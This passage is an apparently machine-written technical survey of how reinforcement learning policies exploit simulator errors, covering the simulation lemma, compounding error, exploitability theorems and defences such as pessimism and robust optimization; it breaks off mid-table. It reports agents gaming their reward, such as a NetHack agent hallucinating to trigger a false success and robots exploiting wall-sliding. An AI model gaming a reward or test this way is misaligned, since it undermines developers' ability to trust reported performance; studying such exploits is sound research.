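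Environments that have caused no trouble so far can still contain exploits. In the dungeon game NetHack, one task is to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. A research team used a language model's judgements of progress to guide an agent's exploration, and the agent scored an unprecedented 40% success rate without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold and began to hallucinate, which in NetHack makes every monster take on a random appearance. The program recorded a success whenever something that looked like the Oracle stood next to the agent. Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit, and the team suspected that theirs did because it explored better.

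### Sliding along walls

The cases so far are mostly anecdotes. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) measured how one exploitable fault affected a simulator's usefulness. They trained nine policies to drive to a given point in Habitat, a simulator of scanned buildings. The policies differed in their input (colour images, depth images or depth estimated from colour) and in the simulator settings used for training. Each trained for 500 million steps in scans of 72 buildings.

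The researchers tested the policies in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres that no policy had seen. They arranged cardboard boxes there in three ways, scanned each arrangement and loaded the scans into Habitat. A small wheeled robot called LoCoBot then drove the same routes as its simulated counterpart. Each of the nine policies drove five routes three times in each arrangement, for a total of 405 runs in reality and 405 in simulation. The real runs took 40.5 hours. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of its goal.

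To compare the two sets of results, Kadian and colleagues used the ordinary (Pearson) correlation coefficient, which they call the *Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient*:

ρ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the scores of policy i in simulation and in reality, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all nine policies. A value of 1 means that the simulated and real scores have a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

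The coefficient was 0.18 for success rates. All but one of the policies succeeded in nearly every simulated run, while their real success rates varied widely. The coefficient was 0.603 for path efficiency, which gives credit for short routes. Nine of the 36 possible pairs of policies ranked in the opposite order in reality.

Much of the problem came from how Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along the surface. Many simulators and game engines work this way because it makes control smoother for people. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from its start to its end, even if that line passed through a wall. A policy could therefore cut corners and record a distance shorter than the shortest valid route. The real robot doesn't slide, because its bump sensors make it stop when it touches something.

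Kadian and colleagues changed the simulator so that robots no longer slid. They also tried eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements, from none up to the full amount in a model based on measurements of real robots. The nine policies stayed the same. With sliding off and no movement error, the correlation for success rose from 0.18 to 0.844, and for path efficiency from 0.603 to 0.875. Five pairs of policies were still in the wrong order. These figures are probably somewhat flattering, since they chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine policies and the same real runs.

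One can also use their results to check whether policies had *learned* to slide. The averages below are for path efficiency, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Policies | Simulated room, sliding on | Simulated room, sliding off | Real room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with sliding (3) | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Trained without sliding (6) | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

With sliding on, the simulator overestimated the performance of the policies trained with sliding by 0.16 and that of the others by 0.08. Allowing sliding raised the simulated scores of eight of the nine policies, including five of the six trained without it, but the average gain was larger for the three trained with it. Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding fail "disastrously" in the real world, yet the three trained with sliding did slightly better there, on average, than the other six. That comparison is confounded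 because those three were also trained without movement error. Still, a policy can exploit a fault in the simulator and also have useful skills.

### Exploitation or poor generalization

A policy that fails outside its simulator may not have exploited the simulator's errors. If a robot arm trained only with ceramic cups can't find a glass one, that is an ordinary failure to generalize, because its grip worked in the simulator for the same reason it would work on a real ceramic cup. Another arm might press its fingertip into the cup's wall until the physics engine throws the cup upwards. That arm is exploiting the simulator, and it would fail even with a real copy of the cup it trained on.

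Testing in new simulated scenes with the same physics helps to tell an exploit from poor generalization. An arm that generalizes poorly will have trouble with new simulated cups, while an exploit will usually keep working, as sliding did in a room the policies had never seen. Another test is to repair the suspected fault and keep the scene the same, and if the score collapses, the policy depended on the fault.

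Zhou and colleagues make that second test very precise. Their software replays a recorded run exactly until a tenth of a second before the suspicious event, then changes one setting of the physics engine while keeping the robot's commands the same. When they limited how fast the engine could push objects apart, 21 of the 40 failures mentioned above became successes, and 10 of 19 successes that contained a false contact became failures. The same limit changed no results in 133 runs without such an event. The 10 false successes look like luck rather than exploitation, since false contacts hindered this policy more often than they helped it. Showing exploitation would also require evidence that training had made the behaviour more common.

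Results that are too good to be true are another warning sign, such as a route shorter than the shortest possible one or a hard problem solved almost at once. So is a high score in simulation but a low one in reality. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained walking policies inside neural networks that predict the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and tested them in the physics simulator MuJoCo rather than on hardware. Inside the networks, policies from three that Singh had rebuilt scored 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, while a policy from the originally released network scored 2.07. In MuJoCo, the three higher-scoring policies fell in every episode, and the fourth fell in 10% of episodes.

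Singh traced this to the training data, which contained 10,000 recorded moments of walking and no falls. In the rebuilt networks, at most 0.2% of simulated episodes ended in a fall, whatever the policy did. The failed policies' states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a policy known to walk, compared with 1.9 times for the policy from the released network. The network didn't generalize to falling and the policies exploited that, so poor generalization and exploitation can be parts of the same failure in a learned simulator.

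However, a policy that goes beyond the data used to fit its simulator isn't necessarily exploiting an error. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) trained a robotic fish in a simulator where thrust depends only on the tail's speed at that instant, so a tiny, fast flutter pushes as hard as a broad, slow stroke. A policy with free control of the tail settled on the flutter. They had fitted their water model to tail movements of 1 to 4 beats per second, but only 44% of the power in the flutter's tail speed lay below 4 beats per second, compared with 97% for a second policy whose beat frequency was capped. In a real pool, the capped policy came within 5 centimetres of 11 of 22 fixed targets. The researchers never tried the flutter on the real fish, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

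## How much can a simulator's error cost the policy trained in it?

Stories of exploitation show that a simulator's errors can hurt a policy's performance in reality, but not by how much. A theorem called the *simulation lemma* bounds the difference between a policy's value in the simulator and its value in reality, provided the simulator is nearly right about each step.

Kearns and Singh proved the first version in 2002, in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Their learning algorithm builds a model of an unknown environment as it explores, and they needed to know how accurate the model had to be. They required every reward and every transition probability in the model to be within α of the truth. To keep the value error below ε, α has to shrink in proportion to (ε/(N·T·G))², where N is the number of states, T the number of steps and G the largest total reward possible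 in T steps. This bound can't be used for a robot whose joint angles can take infinitely many values, because N is then infinite. Later versions measure the error of a step differently, so their bounds don't depend on N.

### The lemma and its proof

Suppose a robot arm closes its fingers on a cup. The grip slips 3% of the time in the simulator and 4% of the time in reality, and otherwise holds. The *total variation distance* between these two distributions is 0.01. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is also the smallest amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

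Let δ be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the simulated and the real distribution of the next state. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon. A policy that earns the full reward at every step then has a value of H, so H is the maximum. For any policy and any starting state s, with V for its value in reality and V̂ for its value in the simulator, the lemma says:

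|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ δH(H − 1)

The proof looks one step ahead. A policy's value is its reward now plus γ times the average value of the next state. If the simulator has the right rewards, the reward now cancels out:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ( E_T[V(s′)] − E_T̂[V̂(s′)] )

E_T is the average over real next states and E_T̂ the average over simulated ones. Adding and subtracting E_T̂[V(s′)] splits the difference in two:

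V(s) − V̂(s) = γ( E_T[V(s′)] − E_T̂[V(s′)] ) + γ E_T̂[ V(s′) − V̂(s′) ]

The first part is the error from this step. The simulator has put at most δ of the probability in the wrong place, and moving it from the best possible state to the worst costs at most H, so this part is at most γδH. The second part is the error from all later steps. It is at most γD, where D is the largest value error at any state. Therefore:

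D ≤ γδH + γD

D ≤ γδH/(1 − γ) = γδH² = δH(H − 1)

The last equality holds because γ = (H − 1)/H.

If the simulator's rewards are also wrong, by at most ε_R per step, the bound grows by ε_R·H. By this formula, with a horizon of 100, a reward error of 0.01 can change a policy's value by at most 1 point out of 100, while a transition error of 0.01 can change it by up to 99.

### A tighter bound

The recursion in the proof overcounts. It allows every step to misplace a fresh δ of probability, so with δ = 0.01 it has misplaced a total of 2 after 200 steps, twice as much probability as there is. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track the overlap between the real and simulated distributions instead. Each step preserves at least a share 1 − δ of the overlap, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. After 200 steps that is still 13%. When the rewards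 are right, their bound is:

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ δH(H − 1) / (1 + δ(H − 1))

No tighter bound holds without further assumptions, because a simple task attains this one. The task gives a reward of 1 per step. In the simulator it never ends, so its value is H. The real system fails permanently with probability δ at each step and gives no reward afterwards, so its value is 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)). The difference between the two values equals the bound. Lobel and Parr put the failure in the simulator instead, but the lemma is symmetric between the two. The risk of failure has the same effect as heavier discounting. With δ = 0.01, it cuts an effective horizon of 100 to about 50.

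The two bounds compare as follows for δ = 0.01:

| Horizon H (also the maximum value) | Classic bound | Tight bound | Tight bound as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 8% |
| 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 | 91% |

At short horizons the two bounds hardly differ. Once δ(H − 1) exceeds 1, the classic bound is larger than the maximum value, so it is uninformative. The tight bound never reaches the maximum, but a guarantee of losing no more than 91% is also of little use. Zakka and colleagues' block-lifting policy had a horizon of about 33 steps, at which an error of 0.01 could reduce its value by up to 24% of the maximum. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that improvements have to come from how engineers fit the simulator, not from a cleverer analysis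 of the gap.

### Why the loss can be twice the value error

The lemma compares one policy in two settings. An engineer who trains in a simulator also needs to compare two policies in one setting. Training produces π̂, the best policy in the simulator, when the engineer would rather have π*, the best policy in reality. The loss from using the wrong one splits into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

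The first and third parts are value errors, each at most B, where B is whichever bound applies. The middle part is zero or negative because no policy beats π̂ in the simulator, so the loss is at most 2B. The loss comes close to 2B when the simulator underestimates the good policy's value and overestimates the bad one's.

A small simulator error can lose the policy almost all of the available reward. Suppose a machine can work, which earns a reward of 1 per step, or wait, which earns 0.02. In reality neither action changes the machine's state, so with a horizon of 100, working is worth 100 and waiting is worth 2. The simulator wrongly gives working a 1% chance per step of breaking the machine permanently, and waiting a 1% chance per step of reaching a state that earns 1 per step forever. So δ is 0.01. In the simulator, working is worth 50.3 and waiting 50.8, so the trained policy waits and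 earns 2 in reality instead of 100. With a horizon of 10, working is worth 9.2 in the same simulator and waiting 1.0, so training finds the right policy.

The factor of two also applies when an agent simulates several options and takes the one that scores best. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) adds that if the best option's true value exceeds the next best's by more than twice the error, the agent will always choose correctly, so a simulator can get every value wrong and still lead to the best policy.

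In an experiment in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), errors in the estimated model caused no loss, because the model gave the best policy in all 200 repetitions. The task was to decide when to replace an engine, and it had only four combinations of state and action. With 25 observations of each, the values computed in the model were wrong by 0.50 on average, while the simulation lemma's bound was 14.0. With 5,000 observations, the error was 0.036 and the bound was 1.02.

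### Compounding error

The δ in the lemma covers every state, including those nobody has recorded. A simulator learned from data is usually accurate near its data and worse elsewhere. It also starts each prediction from the previous one, which can lead to *compounding error*. A small error puts the simulated robot in a slightly wrong position, from which the next prediction may be worse.

How fast errors grow depends on the system. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard analysis, which measures errors as distances rather than probabilities. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε, and the dynamics multiply any existing difference between two states by at most L. After n steps the error is at most:

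ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

An error of one millimetre per step adds up to five centimetres after 50 steps if L = 1, and can exceed a metre if L = 1.1. If L = 0.9, it never exceeds one centimetre. Small errors shrink when a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl and grow when a pencil is balanced on its tip.

A learned simulator's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, or more slowly. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four learned simulators over increasing numbers of steps. One had fairly low errors at first, but they then grew exponentially. The errors of the other three grew more slowly. On a task with a spinning object, errors fell over time, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

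Error late in a simulation can come from compounding or from moments that are simply harder to predict. *SkyJEPA* (2026), which presents a learned simulator for small four-rotor drones, separates the two by running the simulator once from its own predictions and once with the drone's true state supplied at every step. If the ratio of the first run's error to the second's is above 1, the excess comes from compounding. About 30 steps in, the error of a more conventional model was growing by about 0.14 per step, and SkyJEPA's by about 0.06. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several remedies for compounding and finds that none eliminates it.

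### When the policy leaves the data behind

Even a simulator with no compounding error can be inaccurate for a new policy, because the policy reaches states the simulator wasn't fitted to. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a helicopter. Engineers record an expert flying a manoeuvre and fit a model to the recordings. The model is accurate near the expert's path, but a policy trained in it flies elsewhere, where the model is poor.

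Their version of the lemma replaces the worst-case error with δ̄, the average total variation distance over the recorded data. In exchange, it needs a measure of how well the data cover each policy. For a policy π, let c_π be the largest ratio between how often π visits a combination of state and action and how often that combination appears in the data. If π̂ is the best policy in the model and π′ is any other policy, then with rewards between 0 and 1:

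V(π′) − V(π̂) ≤ (c_π̂ + c_π′) · δ̄H(H − 1)

If the data match both policies perfectly, both ratios are 1 and the bound has the same factor of two as before. Suppose instead that the data match π′ perfectly, but π̂ spends 10% of its time in a situation that makes up 0.1% of the data, so c_π̂ is at least 100. With H = 10 and an average error of only 0.001, the bound rises from 0.18 to at least 9.1 out of 10. Ross and Bagnell show that their bound is tight too, and they expect the bad case to occur in practice because training exploits the model's errors in rarely visited regions.

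An engineer can't know c_π̂ before training, because π̂ doesn't exist yet. Ross and Bagnell instead train a policy in the current model, run it on the real system, add the new recordings to the data, fit the model again and repeat. Half of each new batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed source, such as an expert. The guarantee for this procedure no longer contains c_π̂. They tested it on a simulated helicopter, which served as the real system. On a hovering task, their procedure did well with all three sources of data, while fitting the model once did well with only one.

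Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, measure the mismatch by comparing policies rather than places. Let ε_m be the model's average error on data from an old policy, taken at the worst time step, and let ε_π be the largest total variation distance, at any state, between the action choices of the old policy and the new one. With rewards of at most 1, the new policy's real value falls short of its value in the model by at most:

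2H(H − 1)(ε_m + 2ε_π) + 4Hε_π

This bound is very pessimistic. Even if the model is perfect wherever the old policy goes (ε_m = 0), with a horizon of 100 the bound reaches 100, and so guarantees nothing, once the new policy's choices differ from the old one's by 0.25%. The bound is this loose because it has to hold even if the model is completely wrong everywhere the old policy didn't go.

Real models generalize better than that. Janner and colleagues found that a model's error rose as the policy moved away from the model's training data, but more slowly when the model had more data. They also derived a bound for short simulations that start from recorded states. By that bound, the best length is zero steps, which means not using the model at all. Yet their method learned some tasks about ten times faster than methods without a model. On a task with a simulated one-legged hopping robot, runs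 of 200 steps in the learned model were accurate enough to be useful, though shorter runs worked better, and runs of 500 steps were too inaccurate. The learned models also tended to underestimate the policies' rewards, the opposite of what exploitation would produce.

*A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar bound using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of error closer to what training minimizes. The bound on the value error then has a term proportional to the square root of the divergence, so reducing the divergence a hundredfold reduces that term only tenfold.

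### Is accumulation really to blame?

Luo and colleagues attribute the common preference for short simulations to errors that compound over the horizon. Jiang (2024) disputes this explanation in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Jiang argues that, in theory, error accumulates no faster when learning with a model than without one, and sometimes more slowly, so if models do badly in practice, the cause must be something else.

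Jiang starts from a form of the lemma that is an exact equation rather than a bound:

V(π) − V̂(π) = (H − 1) · E_d[ E_T[V̂(s′)] − E_T̂[V̂(s′)] ]

E_d is the average over the states and actions that the policy meets in reality, with later ones counting less. Errors in places the policy never reaches don't matter, and errors in opposite directions cancel. This helps explain why measured value errors are often far below the worst case.

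The theory assumes that the simulator's next-state *probabilities* are close to the real ones. Many learned simulators instead predict a single next state and are trained to minimize its distance from the actual one, for example the average difference in pixel brightness. A small prediction error doesn't imply a small total variation distance. Jiang cites work from 2017 in which models trained on raw pixels produced pictures that the real system could never show. If the total variation distance had been small, most simulated pictures would have been possible ones. On this account, the theory's assumption already fails at the first step.

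Minimizing distance still makes sense if nearby states have similar values. Suppose moving a state by one unit changes its simulated value by at most K, and the simulator's predictions are off by an average distance d along the policy's real path. If both systems are deterministic, the equation above gives a value error of at most (H − 1)·K·d.

This rescues many practical methods, but the accumulation that Jiang plays down can still enter through K. If the dynamics magnify small differences, two nearby states can lead to very different futures and so have very different values. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) makes the connection explicit with a bound that requires γ·L_f·(1 + L_π) < 1, where L_f limits how much the dynamics magnify differences and L_π limits how sharply the policy reacts to them. With γ = 0.99, L_f·(1 + L_π) has to stay below about 1.01,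 so the system can hardly magnify differences. What happens beyond that limit is an open question.

Timor and colleagues tested their bound on 525 small artificial problems. It held every time and was almost exact in the worst cases, but it was typically 29 times too large on one family of problems and 286 times too large on the other.

Experiments also show directly that long simulations can work. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) routinely ran learned models for 64 to 512 steps, stopping a run when the predictions of several models differed too much. Their method matched leading conservative methods across 33 datasets, and versions limited to short runs failed. A short run relies heavily on an estimate of all later reward, which was often much too high in their experiments. A longer run relies on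 it less. This result fits Jiang's account better than the view that accumulating error ruins any long simulation, although the runs continued only while the models' predictions were close enough.

### Linear or quadratic?

Jiang says the error grows linearly with the horizon H, and Luo and colleagues say it grows quadratically, but they are describing the same bound in different units. Measured in points of reward, the error is at most δH(H − 1), which is quadratic in H. The maximum value is H, so as a share of that maximum the error is at most δ(H − 1), which is linear.

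A task that lasts exactly H steps, without discounting, shows where the two factors of H come from. After t steps the simulator has misplaced at most tδ of the probability, and this costs at most tδ points at that step. The total is:

δ(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = δH(H − 1)/2

One factor comes from the growing amount of misplaced probability, and the other from the number of rewards it affects. A reward error has only the second factor. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) finds the same contrast for simulators that represent the world as a network of linked objects.

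If a task gives a reward only once, at the end, the second factor disappears. A developer might score a customer-service conversation this way, with 1 if the agent solved the problem and 0 if not. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* shows that the error from wrong transitions is then at most δH and can't exceed 1. For δ = 0.01 and a 20-turn conversation, it is at most 0.2.

Some theorems give bounds that barely depend on the horizon. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves one for tasks whose total reward lies between 0 and 1. This doesn't contradict the results above, because the theorem concerns how many recorded episodes a learner needs and doesn't hold δ fixed. Longer episodes contain more transitions to learn from, and the model improves as the data grow. The theorem also assumes that the true transition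 rule is among the candidates the learner considers. A physics engine that leaves out the play in a robot's gears doesn't meet that assumption, and recording more episodes won't change this.

### Why nobody can fill in δ

To use the lemma on a real simulator, an engineer would need a number for δ. In the engine-replacement problem, the engineer can get one by counting how often each outcome follows each action. But δ is the worst error over all states and actions, and a robot has infinitely many of both. Because the robot never returns to exactly the same state, the engineer sees only one outcome from each state and can't observe the distribution of outcomes. Ross and Bagnell point out that their average error can't be computed directly from recorded transitions either.

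For a typical physics engine, δ may also be useless even if it could be measured, because total variation ignores how far apart outcomes are. If an engine predicts a single position for the cup and the real cup lands very slightly away from it, the two distributions have no outcome in common and δ is 1. The tight bound is then H − 1, which guarantees nothing beyond the first step's reward. Zakka and colleagues' simulator would do this badly on δ too, yet their block-lifting policy transferred. Bounds based on distance avoid the problem, but they need values to change smoothly, and values change abruptly where a grip starts to slip.

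The lemma also assumes that the simulator and reality have the same set of states. Real motors have a temperature, which many simulators leave out. The engineer can treat temperature as a source of randomness, but then the real distribution of the next state depends on how hard the robot has been working, so there is no single real distribution to compare with the simulator's.

With simulated people, it isn't clear what the state is. A customer's next reply depends on mood, earlier dealings with the company and what the customer wants, and the developer records little of this. The developer also can't return the same customer to the same moment to get another reply. Total variation between exact replies would be a poor measure anyway. If a simulated customer always writes "yes, please" where the real one always writes "yes", δ is 1, although the service agent would probably do the same thing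 next.

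## Can training be protected against a simulator's errors?

The simulation lemma limits the error in a policy's simulated value, but training keeps any change to the policy that raises that value. This does harm when the change lowers the policy's real value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that almost every imperfect simulator ranks some pair of policies in the reverse of their real order. Defences can therefore only make these reversals smaller, or make training less likely to find them.

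### Why some reversals are unavoidable

The paper calls a simulator *exploitable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_sim(π′) > J_sim(π)

For large sets of policies, the theorem rules out a crude simulator that is safe because its only error is to give equal scores to some policies whose real values differ. The theorem covers any two transition rules that are *non-trivial* (neither gives every policy the same value) and *non-equivalent* (they don't order the policies identically, ties included). Such a pair is exploitable on every policy set that contains an *open subset*, meaning a policy together with all policies whose action probabilities are close enough to its own.

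The proof compares the real and simulated gradients of J. The gradient at a policy is the direction of change in the action probabilities that raises J fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, some change v raises the real value and lowers the simulated one. A small step along v and a small step against it then give two policies whose real and simulated values are in opposite orders. Otherwise, the gradients point the same way throughout the open subset. Value is one polynomial in the action probabilities divided by another, so this agreement extends from the subset to all policies. Every pair of policies then has the same order under both transition rules, which the theorem has already excluded.

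Considering only good policies doesn't help, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, had proved the corresponding result for rewards. They call two reward functions *hackable* if the functions rank some pair of policies, run in the same environment, in opposite orders. Their proof relies on value being linear in the reward. Value isn't linear in the transition probabilities, so the newer theorem needed a different argument, which yields their result as a special case.

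If an engineer has only a finite list of policies, then under a mild condition there is always a non-trivial substitute reward whose ordering of the policies differs from the original only in ties, so it reverses no pair. There is no such guarantee for substitute transitions. The paper's counterexample is harmless, though. One of its three policies always earns the reward, one sometimes does and one never does, so every possible simulator ranks them correctly.

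### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

These definitions are strict, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes for the reward version. A single reversed pair is enough, even if the two policies differ by only a millionth of a point. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adds a looser definition, which calls a simulator *ε-exploitable* if it reverses some pair of policies that differ by more than ε both in reality and in the simulator.

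Adding the two differences gives the sum of two value errors, one for each policy. If both differences exceed ε, at least one of the value errors must too. So there can be no such reversal as long as the tight simulation lemma keeps every value error at or below ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a transition error of at most δ, this holds up to an effective horizon of

H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

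For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, and the *safe horizon* is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. A rougher rule, √(ε/δ), gives 10. Planning 100 steps ahead with the same tolerance of one point would require a simulator error of about 0.0001.

Beyond the safe horizon, a simulator can cause a large loss without being ε-exploitable. For the machine that could work or wait, the simulator scored waiting only half a point higher than working, so the reversal doesn't count as exploitable for ε = 1, yet in reality waiting was 98 points worse. Within the safe horizon, each value error is at most ε, so the trained policy loses at most 2ε.

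The theorem and the formula assume finite numbers of states and actions, and the paper leaves continuous systems such as robots to future work. Using the formula also requires knowing δ, which engineers can rarely measure. The formula still supports the simple defence of training with a smaller discount factor than the task calls for. Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that a shorter horizon works better when a model is built from little data.

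The drawback is that the policy neglects later consequences. With the horizon of 33 steps that Zakka and colleagues used for block lifting, a reward two seconds away keeps 30% of its weight, compared with 2% for a horizon of 11 steps. At 11 steps, the reward for lifting the block would do little to reinforce reaching for it first.

### Penalizing what the simulator doesn't know

Pessimistic methods keep the horizon unchanged and penalize the agent for entering unfamiliar situations. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) is an early example for simulators learned from a fixed set of recordings. It divides combinations of state and action into known ones, where the simulator's error is guaranteed to be at most α, and unknown ones. Any unknown combination sends the simulated agent to a state called HALT, where it stays and receives a penalty at every step.

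If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the penalty is 1 per step and the starting states are right, every policy satisfies

J_pessimistic(π) ≤ J_real(π) + 2αH(H − 1)

A policy can therefore no longer earn a high score from errors in the unknown region. However, the guarantee allows an extra loss of up to 2H·E[γᵀ], where T is the number of steps before the best real policy first enters that region. With a horizon H of 100, that is 181 points out of a possible 200 if T is 10, and about one point if T is 500. On standard benchmarks, the method had the best result in 12 of 20 settings, compared with 5 for the best earlier algorithm. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same construction, but its HALT state gives zero reward instead of a penalty.

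Since engineers can't compute the real error, they need a substitute for it. The usual one is an *ensemble*, several networks trained to make the same predictions. Where data are plentiful the networks tend to agree, and strong disagreement suggests that they are guessing. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes how a method called MOPO subtracts the disagreement u from the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

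The penalty weight λ must be neither too low nor too high. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, trained walking policies for the ANYmal D robot inside an ensemble of five networks. With λ at 0.5 or below, policies scored well in the learned model, but outside it they collided with things or failed to walk. With λ at 2 or above, the robot often stood still. A value of 1 worked. They also trained a policy from about an hour of recordings of the real robot and ran it on the hardware, but they report only a video of this, with no success rate. The recordings contained no falls. The same gap ruined the policies in Singh's audit, but here the penalty discouraged the policy from leaving the recorded behaviour.

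Somebody had to test the policies outside the learned model to find out that 1 was the right weight. Such testing is common. Ni and colleagues tuned their method by its performance in the true environment, and say that the methods they compared it with were tuned the same way. Benchmark scores in this field therefore partly reflect access to the true environment, which the methods are supposed to do without.

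Pessimism can also rule out the best action. In a small example from Ni and colleagues, an agent chooses repeatedly between two options but has data only on the first, which gives a reward half the time. The ensemble's predictions differ about ten times more for the second option than for the first. If the penalty for this disagreement is large enough, the agent always takes the first option, even if the second would give a reward every time. Without the penalty, an agent with a memory tries the second option briefly and then keeps whichever is better.

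On 12 walking and running datasets, the method averaged 80.1 without a penalty, 80.4 with λ = 0.2 and 57.4 with λ = 5, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. The penalty's effect varied widely between tasks. On one dataset from a one-legged hopping robot, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

When disagreement is used only to cut off simulated runs, the threshold has to be high. Ni and colleagues stop a run at the highest level of disagreement in the recorded data. When they stopped at the 90th percentile instead, the average fell from 80.1 to 22.5. Shorter runs depend more on the inflated estimate of later reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate has 95% of its full weight when a run stops after 5 steps and 8% when it stops after 256.

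Disagreement is also a poor guide to danger. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot crossing a 10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. At each step, a planner compared 50 possible sequences of ten actions inside a learned model. Without a penalty, 26% of episodes ended in a collision. A penalty on ensemble disagreement raised this to 34%. Disagreement was only weakly correlated with closeness to a collision (about 0.11). In narrow corridors, the planner avoided unpredictable places by steering the robot closer to obstacles.

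With the same model and planner, a penalty based on the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle cut collisions to 1%. A small network trained on past collisions cut them to 14%. Wang classes both as feedback from the world, although the model also predicts the distances along a planned path. The experiment shows that a place can be both predictable and dangerous, not that the penalty meant to keep a policy away from the model's errors failed at that job. Wang limits the finding to settings where the robot can't observe everything and failure is abrupt.

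### Preparing for the worst simulator

An ensemble can also serve as a set of candidate realities. *Robust optimization* looks for the policy whose worst result across a set 𝓜 of plausible simulators is as good as possible:

π* = arg max_π min_{m ∈ 𝓜} J_m(π)

Domain randomization maximizes average performance over simulators. Suppose a firm grip holds a cup 90% of the time in all ten simulators, while a quick grip holds it 99% of the time in nine of them and 40% in the tenth. Domain randomization favours the quick grip because its average is higher, at about 93%, while robust optimization favours the firm grip because its worst result is 90% rather than 40%.

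If the real system belongs to the set of simulators, the policy can't do worse in reality than its worst simulated result. But a small set may exclude the real system, and a large one can include simulators so difficult that no useful policy does well in all of them.

Ni and colleagues treat the uncertainty penalty as a softer form of the same idea. In their comparison, the stricter form had no clear advantage. RAMBO, which alters its learned model during training to make the current policy perform badly, averaged 68.9 on the 12 datasets. MOPO averaged 70.3, and the best pessimistic method averaged 83.6.

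### Training the simulator against the policy

The defences described so far leave the simulator's errors in place and restrict the policy. An engineer can also try to repair the errors that a policy could exploit, which ordinary fitting doesn't target. In Wang's arena, one model had half the prediction error of another, but the two gave statistically equivalent results when used for planning.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* proposes fitting the simulator M̂ to the real system M by solving

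min_M̂ max_π | V_π(M) − V_π(M̂) |

One side looks for the policy whose value the simulator gets most wrong, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that error. A simulator trained this way can ignore static on a background television, because the screen has no effect on any policy's value, whereas a model fitted in the ordinary way to predict the whole scene may use much of its capacity on the static.

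Searching through all policies would be impractical, so the method trains a *critic*, a network that learns to tell real next states from simulated ones. The critic's output is limited in how sharply it can change, so its best score estimates the distance between the distributions of real and simulated next states. This distance becomes the reward in a second reinforcement learning problem, in which a policy acts in the real system and is rewarded for reaching states where the simulator is wrong. The paper proves that no policy's value error exceeds the largest total of this reward, multiplied by γ and by a constant for how sharply values change between nearby states. This is only an upper bound, so the policy that finds the most simulator error isn't necessarily the one whose value is most wrong.

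The new recordings go into the training data, and the cycle repeats. Ross and Bagnell also collected new data in rounds, but with a policy trained to do well in the current model.

In a simple demonstration, an agent had to cross a flat area through a small gap in a wall, where a strong wind pushed it downwards. The first data covered the gap poorly, and the fitted simulator did not reproduce the wind. The critic marked the wall and the gap as having the largest errors, and the next rounds sampled heavily there. The final simulator reproduced the downward push.

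The paper then tests prediction on five control tasks, starting from data that under-represent sensitive regions such as ground contacts and joint limits. The figures are root-mean-square prediction errors, so lower is better.

| Task | All regions, ordinary fit | All regions, policy-aware | Sensitive regions, ordinary fit | Sensitive regions, policy-aware |
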